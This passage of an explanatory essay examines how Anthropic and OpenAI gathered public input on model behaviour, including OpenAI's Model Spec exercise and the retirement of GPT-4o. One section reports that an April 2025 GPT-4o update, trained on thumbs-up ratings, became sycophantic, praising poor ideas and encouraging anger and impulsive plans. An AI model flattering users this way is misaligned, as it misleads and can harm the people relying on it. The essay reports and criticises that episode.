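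The two lists of principles overlapped by about half. The voting process left out some of the harder questions, such as whether an AI should put the common good above individual liberty, because the groups disagreed. If these judgements follow the same pattern as the kidney choices, people are also most consistent about the statements that nearly everyone accepts. Choosing by consensus would then produce a fairly stable set of rules that gives little guidance in close cases.

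The experiment had a limited effect on the product. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added one principle from the project, on respect for disability rights. In January 2026 it replaced its list of principles with a much longer constitution that explains the reasoning behind them. Anthropic described getting feedback from outside experts and Claude models, but did not mention a second public vote. It expects to keep revising the document, and its staff decide when and how.

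### Public input on OpenAI's rules

In 2023 OpenAI funded ten teams to test ways of involving the public in decisions about AI. In January 2024 it reported that many teams had found opinions changing often, even from day to day. It concluded that a public process should be thorough enough to reach people's more fundamental values, which are harder to change, and sensitive enough or repeated often enough to detect meaningful changes in their views.

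OpenAI's next large exercise, described in *Collective alignment: public input on our Model Spec*, which it published in August 2025, had one round. More than 1,000 people in several countries ranked possible replies to difficult prompts and explained their rankings. OpenAI then used a model to rank the same replies according to the Model Spec, the company's public document on how its models should behave, and looked for places where the two sets of rankings differed.

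OpenAI started from the Spec and used people's answers only as a source of possible amendments. It reported that participants mostly agreed with the Spec. Staff turned the disagreements into proposed changes and adopted some of them, mainly to clarify the wording. They declined to allow large-scale political content tailored to particular audiences, because of the risk of manipulation. They also postponed a change on erotic content for adults, saying it fitted their aims but needed more work.

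Publishing the refusals lets people see where OpenAI overruled them. But participants had no vote on the final text, and nobody outside the company could require it to accept a proposal. Other researchers can use the data OpenAI released to test different ways of combining the answers, but not to separate firm views from passing ones.

Neither company reported asking the same people the same questions again. If just 200 of the original participants had ranked some of the same replies again a month later, OpenAI could have checked whether the disagreements behind its amendments had persisted.

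### Too much weight on a thumbs-up

Developers also collect opinions continuously through buttons that let users rate replies. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made it much more sycophantic. The updated model praised poor ideas and encouraged users' doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

OpenAI explained the mistake in two posts, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this, together with other changes, had weakened the main reward that kept sycophancy in check. The update did well in automated tests, and users who tried it in a trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt something was slightly off, but the company had no launch test for sycophancy and released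 the update.

People may have liked each of ChatGPT's flattering replies when they rated it, so the ratings weren't necessarily noisy, and collecting more of them would have reinforced the same mistake. OpenAI said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

It promised to test for sycophancy, to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when its metrics looked good, and to give long-term satisfaction more weight. The first two changes give staff a reason to overrule users' ratings. The third is less clearly an improvement, because a system can also raise long-term satisfaction by influencing what users want.

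### Users who wanted the old model back

Four months later, OpenAI faced the opposite complaint. When it launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu, and many users protested that they had lost a model whose warmth they valued or whose behavior their work depended on. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the next day that paying users could have it back, and the company soon restored it. He later promised plenty of notice before any future removal. OpenAI also made GPT-5 warmer within about a week.

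These users wanted the product to stay the same, and their preferences may not have changed when the product did. Their protest shows that consistency can matter in chatbots too. It is weaker evidence of what most users wanted, since people who were content with GPT-5 had no reason to protest.

OpenAI could satisfy both groups by offering two models, whereas a hospital can't give one kidney to two patients. The arrangement lasted six months. In January 2026, OpenAI announced with about two weeks' notice that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day and that their feedback had shaped the personality of its newer models. Given the size of ChatGPT's audience, 0.1% could still be hundreds of thousands of people, who could complain or leave but had no power to keep the model available.
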